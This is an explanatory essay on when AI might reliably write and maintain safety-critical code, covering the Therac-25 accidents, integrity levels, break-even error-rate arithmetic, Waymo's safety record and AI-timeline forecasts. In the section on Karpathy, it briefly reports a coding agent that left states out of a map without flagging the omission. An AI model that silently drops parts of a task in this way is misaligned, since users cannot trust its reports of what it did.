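# When AI will reliably write and maintain safety-critical code, and why confidence differs between fields of engineering

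## What is safety-critical code, and what would AI have to do to take it over?

Safety-critical code is software whose failure can cause death, injury or severe damage. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, applies the brakes in cars, controls the dose from hospital drug pumps and shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers write it under standards that require far more planning, documentation and checking than a website or an office program gets.

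AI systems already do much of the programmer's work on ordinary software. *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, describes coding agents that edit files, run the program, read the error messages and fix what failed. When they could do the same for the software in an aircraft or an infusion pump depends on how much of the job we include and which moment we count as AI having taken it over.

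### Errors, failures and hazards

Safety engineers distinguish between errors and failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines both terms in its guidance for aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). An error is a mistake, for example in the requirements, design or code. A failure is an event in operation that stops something from working as intended, so that it either does nothing or does the wrong thing. An error can cause a failure, but it may also remain in a program for years without causing one.

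A hazard is a state of the system from which harm can follow. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby gives the example of a fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. He points out that an automatic fire-suppression system reduces that hazard but creates new ones, since designers must now ask what happens if the suppression system malfunctions.

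The failure rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. For functions that act only when called on, such as an emergency reactor shutdown, engineers count dangerous failures per demand instead.

Verification checks that the code meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification describes what the system should do in the world. Fully verified code can still kill someone if its specification leaves out a situation that later occurs.

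### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if the settings were unsafe. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to include all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer had developed that software over several years, reusing routines from older machines.

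In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she started the treatment the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after the machine's frequent pauses. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to about a centimetre of his back. He died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died within the month.

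The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, which Leveson and Turner trace to timing. Several parts of the program ran at once and shared memory. One part accepted what the operator typed, another set the strength of the beam, and a third moved the equipment that shapes it. Once the program had marked data entry as complete, the part that set the beam did not read the entries again. It then took about eight seconds to set magnets. A practised operator could correct an entry in that time, but the correction reached the moving equipment and not the beam settings, and the software did not check that the two matched.

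The same error existed in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, because beginners edited their entries in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs. Examining the code alone therefore cannot show that it is safe, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

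AECL's numerical safety estimates did not prevent accidents either. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company blamed a switch, changed it, and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The Tyler deaths followed, and in January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington. The eventual remedy included hardware that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner report that an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not claim that anyone had found every software fault, but was confident that the added safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

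The Therac-25 is a misleading example in one respect, because its faults lay in the code. Most accidents involving computers come from the requirements, because somebody omitted a condition or misjudged how the surroundings would behave. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, repeats this judgement after three decades of accident reports, though without a tally. She also complains that nearly all standards still concentrate on whether the code matches its requirements. If she is right, an AI that turned every specification into faultless code would leave the more common cause of software accidents in place, so it would also have to help validate the requirements.

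### Integrity levels

Safety standards grade each function by the harm its failure could cause. The grade, called an integrity level, sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function. Three grading schemes matter most here, and their letters are easy to confuse because A is the most demanding grade in aircraft but the least demanding in cars.

| Field | Standard | Grades, from least to most demanding | What decides the grade |
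|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | DO-178C | E, D, C, B, A | The worst effect on the aircraft if the software fails |
| Industrial control | IEC 61508 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much the safety function must reduce the risk |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity of injury, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver can control it |

SIL stands for safety integrity level and ASIL for automotive safety integrity level. In industrial control, each SIL has a range of allowed rates of dangerous failure. For a function that works continuously, the range is one failure per 100,000 to one million hours at SIL 1, and one per 100 million to one billion hours at SIL 4.

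The best-known figure comes from aviation. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The average probability of such a condition should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The limit is looser for less severe conditions, at 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

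The billion came out of a short piece of arithmetic for the Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That left a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the budget equally:

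10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

So the figure limits each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. The FAA also treats the figure as an aid to judgement, so meeting it is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. No single failure may bring the aircraft down, however improbable.

None of this sets a failure rate for code. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022), a page from a company that sells verification tools, explains that engineers can calculate the failure rate of a mechanical and electronic system from the known failure rates of its parts. Software does not wear out. It fails only because of errors in the program, each of which causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The avionics standard therefore requires evidence that the software is correct. In DO-178B, the version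 that Rushby describes, Level A software must satisfy 66 objectives, Level B 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28. The objectives include reviews, tests and tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it.

The aircraft's requirements are failure rates, while the software's objectives all concern correctness, and the standard does not explain how more work on correctness lowers the failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum. One answer, which he credits to Bertolini, Strigini and Littlewood, is that extra evidence raises the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults. Whether or not that answer works in detail, the 10⁻⁹ requirement applies to the aircraft function, so it is a mistake to say that AI-written code must meet it alone. Backups and independent monitors can help the function meet it, but they help less if they share code, because computers that run the same program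 also share its errors.

When Rushby wrote, the method had an excellent record, with no crash in passenger service attributed to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor, as its design allowed. These crashes fit Leveson's point about requirements.

### Code that stays still

An AI system that writes flight-control software finishes its work before the aircraft takes off. The aircraft runs an ordinary program, which engineers can freeze, read line by line, test and compare with last year's version, as they would if a person had written it.

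The question of when AI will write and maintain safety-critical code concerns ordinary programs, not neural networks that run inside a product, such as one that recognises pedestrians for an automatic brake. Such a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement, so it needs different assurance methods.

### Three degrees of takeover

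The smallest step is for AI to draft code while engineers check all of it. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) shows why the checking matters. Umer asked five chatbots for short checksum routines that complied fully with MISRA C++, a set of rules that keeps programmers away from error-prone parts of the language. An automatic checker found between 13 and 67 violations in each answer. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the counts are weak evidence about current AI. Having AI draft and engineers check is still a natural starting point, because the AI saves typing while safety depends on the people and tools that examine the result. The time engineers need to read the code limits the gain.

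In a larger step, AI would write the code and machine-checked evidence would replace most of the reading. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a working example for small robot controllers. An AI model writes a program in Java, and other software translates it into mathematical models. Three verification tools then check those models, and each failure goes back to the AI as an instruction for the next attempt, so the developer never has to read the mathematics. On three controllers, the largest of them 618 lines long, all 15 runs with this feedback produced verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without it did.

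People still wrote the requirements in that experiment, between 23 and 81 for each controller, and the proofs hold only if the translation from Java is faithful. This means trusting the requirements and the tools instead of the programmer. Wei and colleagues describe the result as a step toward certification, which is fair because 618 lines is very little code compared with an airliner's software.

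To take over fully, AI would have to own the code, which means looking after it through years of changes. Gradient Institute likens writing code to drafting a paragraph, and building software to publishing and maintaining a public service that thousands of people depend on. An aircraft type's software may stay in service for decades. In that time, sensors go out of production, operators report odd behaviour, and new functions have to work alongside old ones. Each time, somebody must decide whether the original safety argument still holds. The FAA requires applicants to at least assess this for any modification to a certificated aeroplane, however small.

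The Therac-25's history is partly about maintenance. Routines that were harmless on one machine became lethal on the next because the hardware around them had changed. In 1985, AECL found problems with the "cursor up" key at two clinics and believed it had fixed them. An operator in Tyler used that key a year later, and nobody can now establish whether the faults were related. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to record the reasons for their design decisions so that a later change does not undo one by accident. An AI that took over such code would need those reasons too, including any that only a retired engineer remembers.

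### Four dates

"When will AI write safety-critical code?" could refer to any of four dates: when AI can do the work as reliably as skilled engineers, when somebody has shown that it can, when regulators accept the practice, or when the practice becomes common.

AI's ability to write code may improve faster than people can show that it is safe to rely on. In mid-2024 the best models solved about a third of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real faults in open-source programs, and two years later the strongest solved roughly 95%, according to Gradient Institute. Those tasks are not safety-critical, and showing that software is safe can take longer. Hospitals had run Therac-25 machines for thousands of hours without an accident before the faults in their software came to light, and the same FDA official doubted that testing would ever expose every error that depended on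 an operator's exact timing. An AI could therefore be good enough for some time before anyone had the evidence to say so.

How soon a new method is accepted depends partly on how often standards are revised. The avionics standard appeared in 1982 and was revised in 1985, 1992 and 2012, the last time after a gap of twenty years. Leveson estimates that a technique written into a standard may stay there for perhaps a decade after it is out of date. Applicants do not always have to wait for a new edition. Rushby notes that DO-178B lets a company propose another method if it serves the same intent. But the standard seldom states that intent, which makes equivalence hard to argue.

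Common practice can lag even further. The 2012 edition allowed formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that code meets a precisely written specification. Fourteen years later, Wei and colleagues report that its use in industry is still limited, mainly because few engineers have the training.

The dates don't have to fall in that order. AECL gave software responsibility for patients' safety before anyone had shown that the software was reliable enough, and a company could do the same with AI-written code where oversight is light. Each date also differs for drafting, writing on machine-checked evidence, and ownership. A forecast that gives one year without naming the task and the kind of date could be right about when AI can draft code in a laboratory but wrong about when it will maintain brake software.

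## Why does a higher cost of failure lower the acceptable error rate?

A forecast for ordinary programming does not apply to brake software. The usual explanation is that a mistake in a brake controller does far more damage than one in a website, so whoever writes the controller must make fewer mistakes. The simple calculation behind this assumes that nobody checks the code, and the acceptable error rate changes a great deal once somebody does.

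### The break-even error rate

Suppose a company can use a piece of AI-written code without checking it. Using the code brings a benefit B, such as the wages it saves. With probability p the code contains a serious fault, and a serious fault costs L. The expected loss is then p × L, and using the code pays only if that is less than the benefit:

pL < B, which means p < B/L.

If a change to a program saves $1,000 and a failure would cost $10,000, perhaps because an online shop goes down for an afternoon, the company can accept a 10% chance of a serious fault. If a failure would cost $100 million, it can accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance. Engineers measure reliability in nines, with each extra nine cutting the error rate tenfold, so 90% success is one nine, 99.9% is three and 99.999% is five. The change needs four more nines in the second case than in the first, even if it is no harder to write.

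The FAA's limits for aircraft, which tighten as the failure condition gets worse, have the same shape.

The rule treats every loss as a sum of money and assumes that the company cares only about averages. A company that would go bankrupt from a $100 million loss has reason to want a p lower than B/L. The rule also assumes that every serious fault causes the loss. On the Therac-20, a potentially lethal fault only blew fuses. If only one serious fault in ten causes the loss, the acceptable p is ten times higher.

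The error rate a manufacturer will accept also depends on how much of the cost it bears. If it expects to bear only $10 million of a $100 million disaster, and patients or passengers bear the rest, its break-even rate is one in 10,000, ten times higher than the break-even rate for everyone combined. This is one reason to have regulators set the limit.

B/L is the break-even rate for each piece of work, so the number of failures also depends on how much work is done. A firm that makes 10,000 such changes a year at exactly the break-even rate should expect a $100 million failure about once a decade. If AI lets it make 100,000 changes a year, it should expect one every year. The savings would also grow tenfold and still offset the expected losses, but the public would notice the failures more than the savings.

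### What checking changes

Makers of brakes and pumps do check their software. Suppose the checks catch a share d of serious faults and cost C for each piece of work, and that engineers repair whatever the checks catch. Using the code now pays if

p(1 − d)L < B − C.

Here p is the author error rate, the share of pieces of work that contain a serious fault when the programmer finishes them. The product p(1 − d) is the residual error rate, the share that still contain one after all checks. If checks catch 99.9% of faults and cost little, an author error rate of 1% is acceptable in the $100 million case, because 1% × 0.1% × $100 million = $1,000. Without checks, the acceptable rate would be a thousand times lower.

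The highest author error rate at which the $1,000 change pays, leaving out the cost of checking, is as follows:

| Cost of failure | No checks | Checks catch 90% | Checks catch 99% | Checks catch 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | no limit |
| $100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A high cost of failure limits the error rate that is acceptable after code has been checked. It limits the author's own error rate only where checks are weak. How much of the delay in AI reliably writing safety-critical code it explains depends on how good testing and proof can be.

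Checks have to be cheap as well as good. If they cost $400, the acceptable error rate in the last cell falls from 1% to 0.6%. If they cost $1,000 or more, they use up the whole saving and no author is accurate enough. Having engineers read every line that an AI drafts is hard to justify for this reason.

The value of d also depends on which mistakes the author tends to make, so it can differ between authors even with the same test suite or review team. Reviewers used to human mistakes may miss an AI's more plausible-looking ones, and tests that an AI writes for its own code may repeat its misunderstanding of the task. If d falls from 99.9% to 99%, the author's allowed error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Verification cannot catch mistakes in the specification, so d is close to zero for them. Whoever writes the requirements, human or AI, must therefore meet nearly the same limit as if nothing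 were checked, unless somebody validates the requirements separately.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, made a well-known version of this argument in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failure does the most harm. This is true of driving, and he thought it was also true of professional software, where one mistake can open a security hole and leak the personal records of hundreds of millions of people. He exempted "vibe coding", his term for letting an AI write a program and mostly trusting the result.

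He called the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and in his experience every further nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. On this view, each of the four nines between the online shop and the $100 million product takes equal work, and a cleverer demonstration would not reduce it.

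This is one engineer's recollection of one project, and he was unsure of the count. Equal amounts of work can also take different amounts of time, because more people or better tools can speed the work up. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related argument against Karpathy's wider forecast that capable agents would take a decade. He argues that AI already speeds up AI research, so it would be strange if the ten years after 2025 resembled the ten before.

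Patel questioned the comparison with driving, suggesting that much of the time in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, and that newer models already have a good deal of both. Karpathy agreed only in part. He said the models still had many gaps, but granted that software is far easier to change than anything physical. Patel also made a point in Karpathy's favor. He said the average human driver makes one mistake every seven years. If a coding agent did seven years' worth of work between disasters, the next disaster would come in much less than seven years, because the agent writes code continuously.

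The larger difference between the two cases is that engineers can check code before a car runs it. A self-driving car acts on its decisions within moments, so nobody can review each one first, and most of the nines have to come from the driving software. The code for a brake controller can wait weeks for tests, reviews and proofs. These checks can supply some of the nines, so part of the work in Karpathy's march of nines can go into building better checks.

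Karpathy soon changed his mind about the agents. According to The Decoder, by January 2026 he thought the leading ones had crossed a threshold of coherence in December 2025. In February he wrote, with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Karpathy kept the caveats in a talk that spring, which Dubach summarises in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He said he could no longer remember when he had last corrected an agent, but he distinguished vibe coding from what he called agentic engineering, in which professionals hold to the old standard of quality and remain responsible for the result. As an example of what goes wrong, he described an agent that matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which failed when someone used two addresses. He also found the agents' code bloated and brittle.

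Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to DoNews, so he now has a commercial interest in how people judge its coding agent, Claude. His later reports are still mixed. *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a seven-hour project in which Claude wrote 45,000 lines of code to combine data from 31 federal agencies into a map of the United States. Karpathy noticed that Claude had left out a few states and territories without flagging it.

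Leaving a state off a hobby map does almost no harm, and a test that counts the states would catch it. Leaving an alarm condition off a drug pump's list could kill a patient, and a test would catch it only if somebody had a complete list to compare against. Karpathy has greatly lowered his estimate of p for ordinary software, but he doesn't withdraw the march of nines in these later statements.

### What Waymo's history shows

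Waymo, the robotaxi company that began inside Google, is the best available test of the analogy, because it has gone further than anyone else from demonstration to service and publishes its mileage. Karpathy remembers a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the project started in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 cities, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

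So about six years passed between an impressive ride and a public service in one city. Whether self-driving is now done depends on the standard. Karpathy told Patel that it was nowhere near done, because he meant a world in which people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo launched before reaching that point, starting where driving was easier and adding places gradually. A company could introduce AI-written code in the same way, starting with functions at low integrity levels. Those first uses would then be little evidence of when AI will write flight controls.

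Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, and the reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95%. In nines, Waymo is about 0.75 nines better than human drivers on injury crashes and 1.3 nines better on serious ones. The figures for serious crashes are based on only about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58.

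The company reported these figures about itself, but an outside study is broadly consistent with them. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reported crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Alongside this record, some faults have persisted. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. In November California barred its cars from freeways after what the state called recurring incursions into construction zones. In one incident, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, without injury or collision. Potter adds in *Waymo Is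 Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second halt in California that year.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses, passing them while they were stopped. Waymo said it had fully deployed a correction by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that federal investigators reopened the matter a year later because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

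So an average over hundreds of millions of miles can look excellent while rare situations keep causing errors after a fix. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers also leave out freeways, where some of the worst lapses occurred. The history supports Karpathy's warning that a good demonstration may come many years before a finished product. It doesn't show whether each additional nine of reliability takes equal work, because nobody outside the company knows how much work each one took.

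### Human error as the standard

Engineers make mistakes too, so perhaps an AI should only have to match them. The break-even rule compares using the code with doing without it. If an engineer would otherwise write the same code, the relevant comparison is between two authors. Suppose the AI does the job for S dollars less and the same checks follow, equally effective for both. The AI is then the better choice if

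(p_AI − p_human)(1 − d)L < S.

As the loss from a failure (L) grows, the AI's error rate must come closer to the human rate. If nobody checks the code, a saving of $1,000 against a loss of $100 million allows the AI an error rate that is higher by one in 100,000. If engineers left serious faults in 1 change per 1,000, the AI could leave them in 1.01. Higher stakes therefore require the AI to match human performance but not exceed it. They also rule out unchecked work by either engineers or the AI, since one fault in 1,000 is a hundred times the break-even rate.

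I think this objection succeeds against anyone who asks AI for perfection.

A human-level standard leaves open which people the AI should match. Streetsblog USA (2026), reporting the IIHS study, called the human-driver bar "way too low" in its headline, and the average driver is sometimes drowsy, distracted or drunk. Flight-control software is written by trained specialists working in teams, so matching them is harder than matching the average driver.

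The human error rate, p_human, is also harder to measure. Even for driving, IIHS found that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, and its researchers sorted through 736 self-driving crashes to find the 22% that a person would probably have reported. Accident and recall reports record software failures in service, but not how many pieces of work engineers finished without a serious fault. Without that number, nobody can calculate p_human.

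Regulators may reject self-driving cars even if they are as safe as human drivers. California said it banned them from freeways because they kept entering construction zones, a reason that didn't depend on their overall crash rate.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. When Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, the company estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, delaying deployment at that scale by a year would have led to about 45 more such crashes.

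The break-even rule can account for this by including the harm that the code prevents in B. Suppose a fault in a drug pump causes expected harm of $50,000 a month, and further checks on an AI-written repair would take three months. Releasing the repair now avoids $150,000 of expected harm. If an error in the repair could cause a loss of $100 million, the acceptable residual error rate is 0.15%, which is 150 times the rate for a change that saves only $1,000.

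The sum assumes that the repair works and that the dangerous product stays in use. AECL's change of switch on the Therac-25 did not work. A hospital that can use another pump while engineers finish their checks loses much less by waiting. The objection is therefore strong for urgent repairs to products with no safe substitute, but weak for a new feature or a cheaper way to write code that already works.

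### One fault in many products

A careless engineer damages the products they work on. If many manufacturers use the same AI model, one recurring error in the code it writes could end up in all their products.

A fault shared by many products can be harder to recover from than independent faults, even when the expected cost is the same. Suppose each of 1,000 products has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that costs $1 million. If the faults are independent, there will most likely be two failures or fewer, and the expected cost is $1 million. If all the products share a single fault, there is a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, and the expected cost is still $1 million. But hospitals can replace one model of pump far more easily than every pump at once. A shared fault can also defeat a backup. Two suppliers working separately might deliver a main computer and a monitor with the same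 mistake, which would make the cost of a failure, L, much larger than either had assumed.

Waymo's fleet is one example. Its November recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One correction to shared software can also reach every car, which is impossible with human drivers, but the correction has to work, as the school-bus episode showed. Copying is older than AI, and the Therac-25 also reused code. But AI could put the same fault in products whose makers share no code, which makes it more important that the checks come from a different source than the code.

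### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety law often requires precautions that cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

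The two rules can lead to different decisions. In the $100 million case, with an author error rate of 0.5% and checks that catch 99.9% of faults, the expected loss is $500. This is less than the $1,000 benefit, so the code passes the break-even test. Suppose a further check would cost $600 and catch 90% of the remaining faults. It would reduce the expected loss by $450, so a company that only compared costs would skip it. Under the British rule, the company would probably have to pay for the check, because $600 is more than $450 but not grossly more.

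This makes the legal limit on residual errors depend on the price of checking. If AI cut the cost of that further check from $600 to $60, a company would have little excuse for skipping it under either rule. An AI author and a set of checks that were acceptable one year could fall short a few years later, even though the product was no more dangerous.

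## When do forecasters expect AI to match human programmers?

The most detailed forecasts of when AI will match human programmers come from people trying to predict when AI will take over AI research. They treat coding as the first part of that work to be automated. Their forecasts are about programmers at AI companies, and the predicted dates have shifted by a year or more at a time.

### Superhuman coders and Automated Coders

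Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to far surpassing the best humans at almost everything during 2027. They later noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year. Their median dates, by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later.

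*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task the leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

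The forecasters used two methods. One extended the trend in AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI completes with a stated probability. The other method estimated when AI would reach top scores on a set of AI research tasks, then added months for each way real work is harder, such as larger programs and less feedback. After allowing for politics and the economy, Eli Lifland's median was 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch arrived at 2033. The ranges were very wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from 2026 to beyond 2050.

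Much of that width came from uncertainty about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) changed the milestone to the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less along the way. Kokotajlo's median forecast became late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032.

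Three months later they moved their forecasts most of the way back. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. Both men shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double after new models continued the fast growth. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was a judgement about what an Automated Coder requires, which no measurement could have settled.

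### The coding-uplift method

Because of the trouble with the finish line, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried a different measure, coding uplift, in their August report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so uplift minus one measures how much it helps. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a fixed interval.

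Let u be today's uplift, T the doubling time and A the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives. The wait is then

T × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

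Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

These alternatives all come from the August post. A study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey. The figure of 32 is the median from the group's full model. Kokotajlo lowered it because AI can also do coding tasks less efficiently than people.

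The doubling time came from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. After correcting for one unusually strong model, the group estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial of early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. A steady bias of this kind would distort estimates of the doubling time less than estimates of today's uplift, because it would inflate the first survey as well as the last. Counting code can also mislead, because more code may not mean more useful results. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher,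 one reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

The August post combined the uplift method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group also concedes in the post that it may have unconsciously confirmed its existing views. Brendan Halstead thought the combined model was too confident and lowered its estimated chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

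### Why the forecast jumped in November

Three months later the group moved its forecast dates much earlier, mainly because of one report. METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

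The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check the main reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

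Doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup for the people doing the research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are coming faster, they must come two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four to nine times. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

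Kokotajlo had used an uplift of 2 in August. If we change that to 10 and keep his other inputs, his formula leaves only 1.1 doublings and predicts an Automated Coder in April 2027. The two uplift figures aren't directly comparable, because Cotra's covers all research labour and Kokotajlo's covers only coding, but the result shows how far the starting point had moved.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone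 than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so the forecast implies that AI will also have automated the companies' coding by then.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their 2027 estimate. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does gave late 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The dates are close together partly because nearly all the methods use data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the conclusion.

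### Other forecasters

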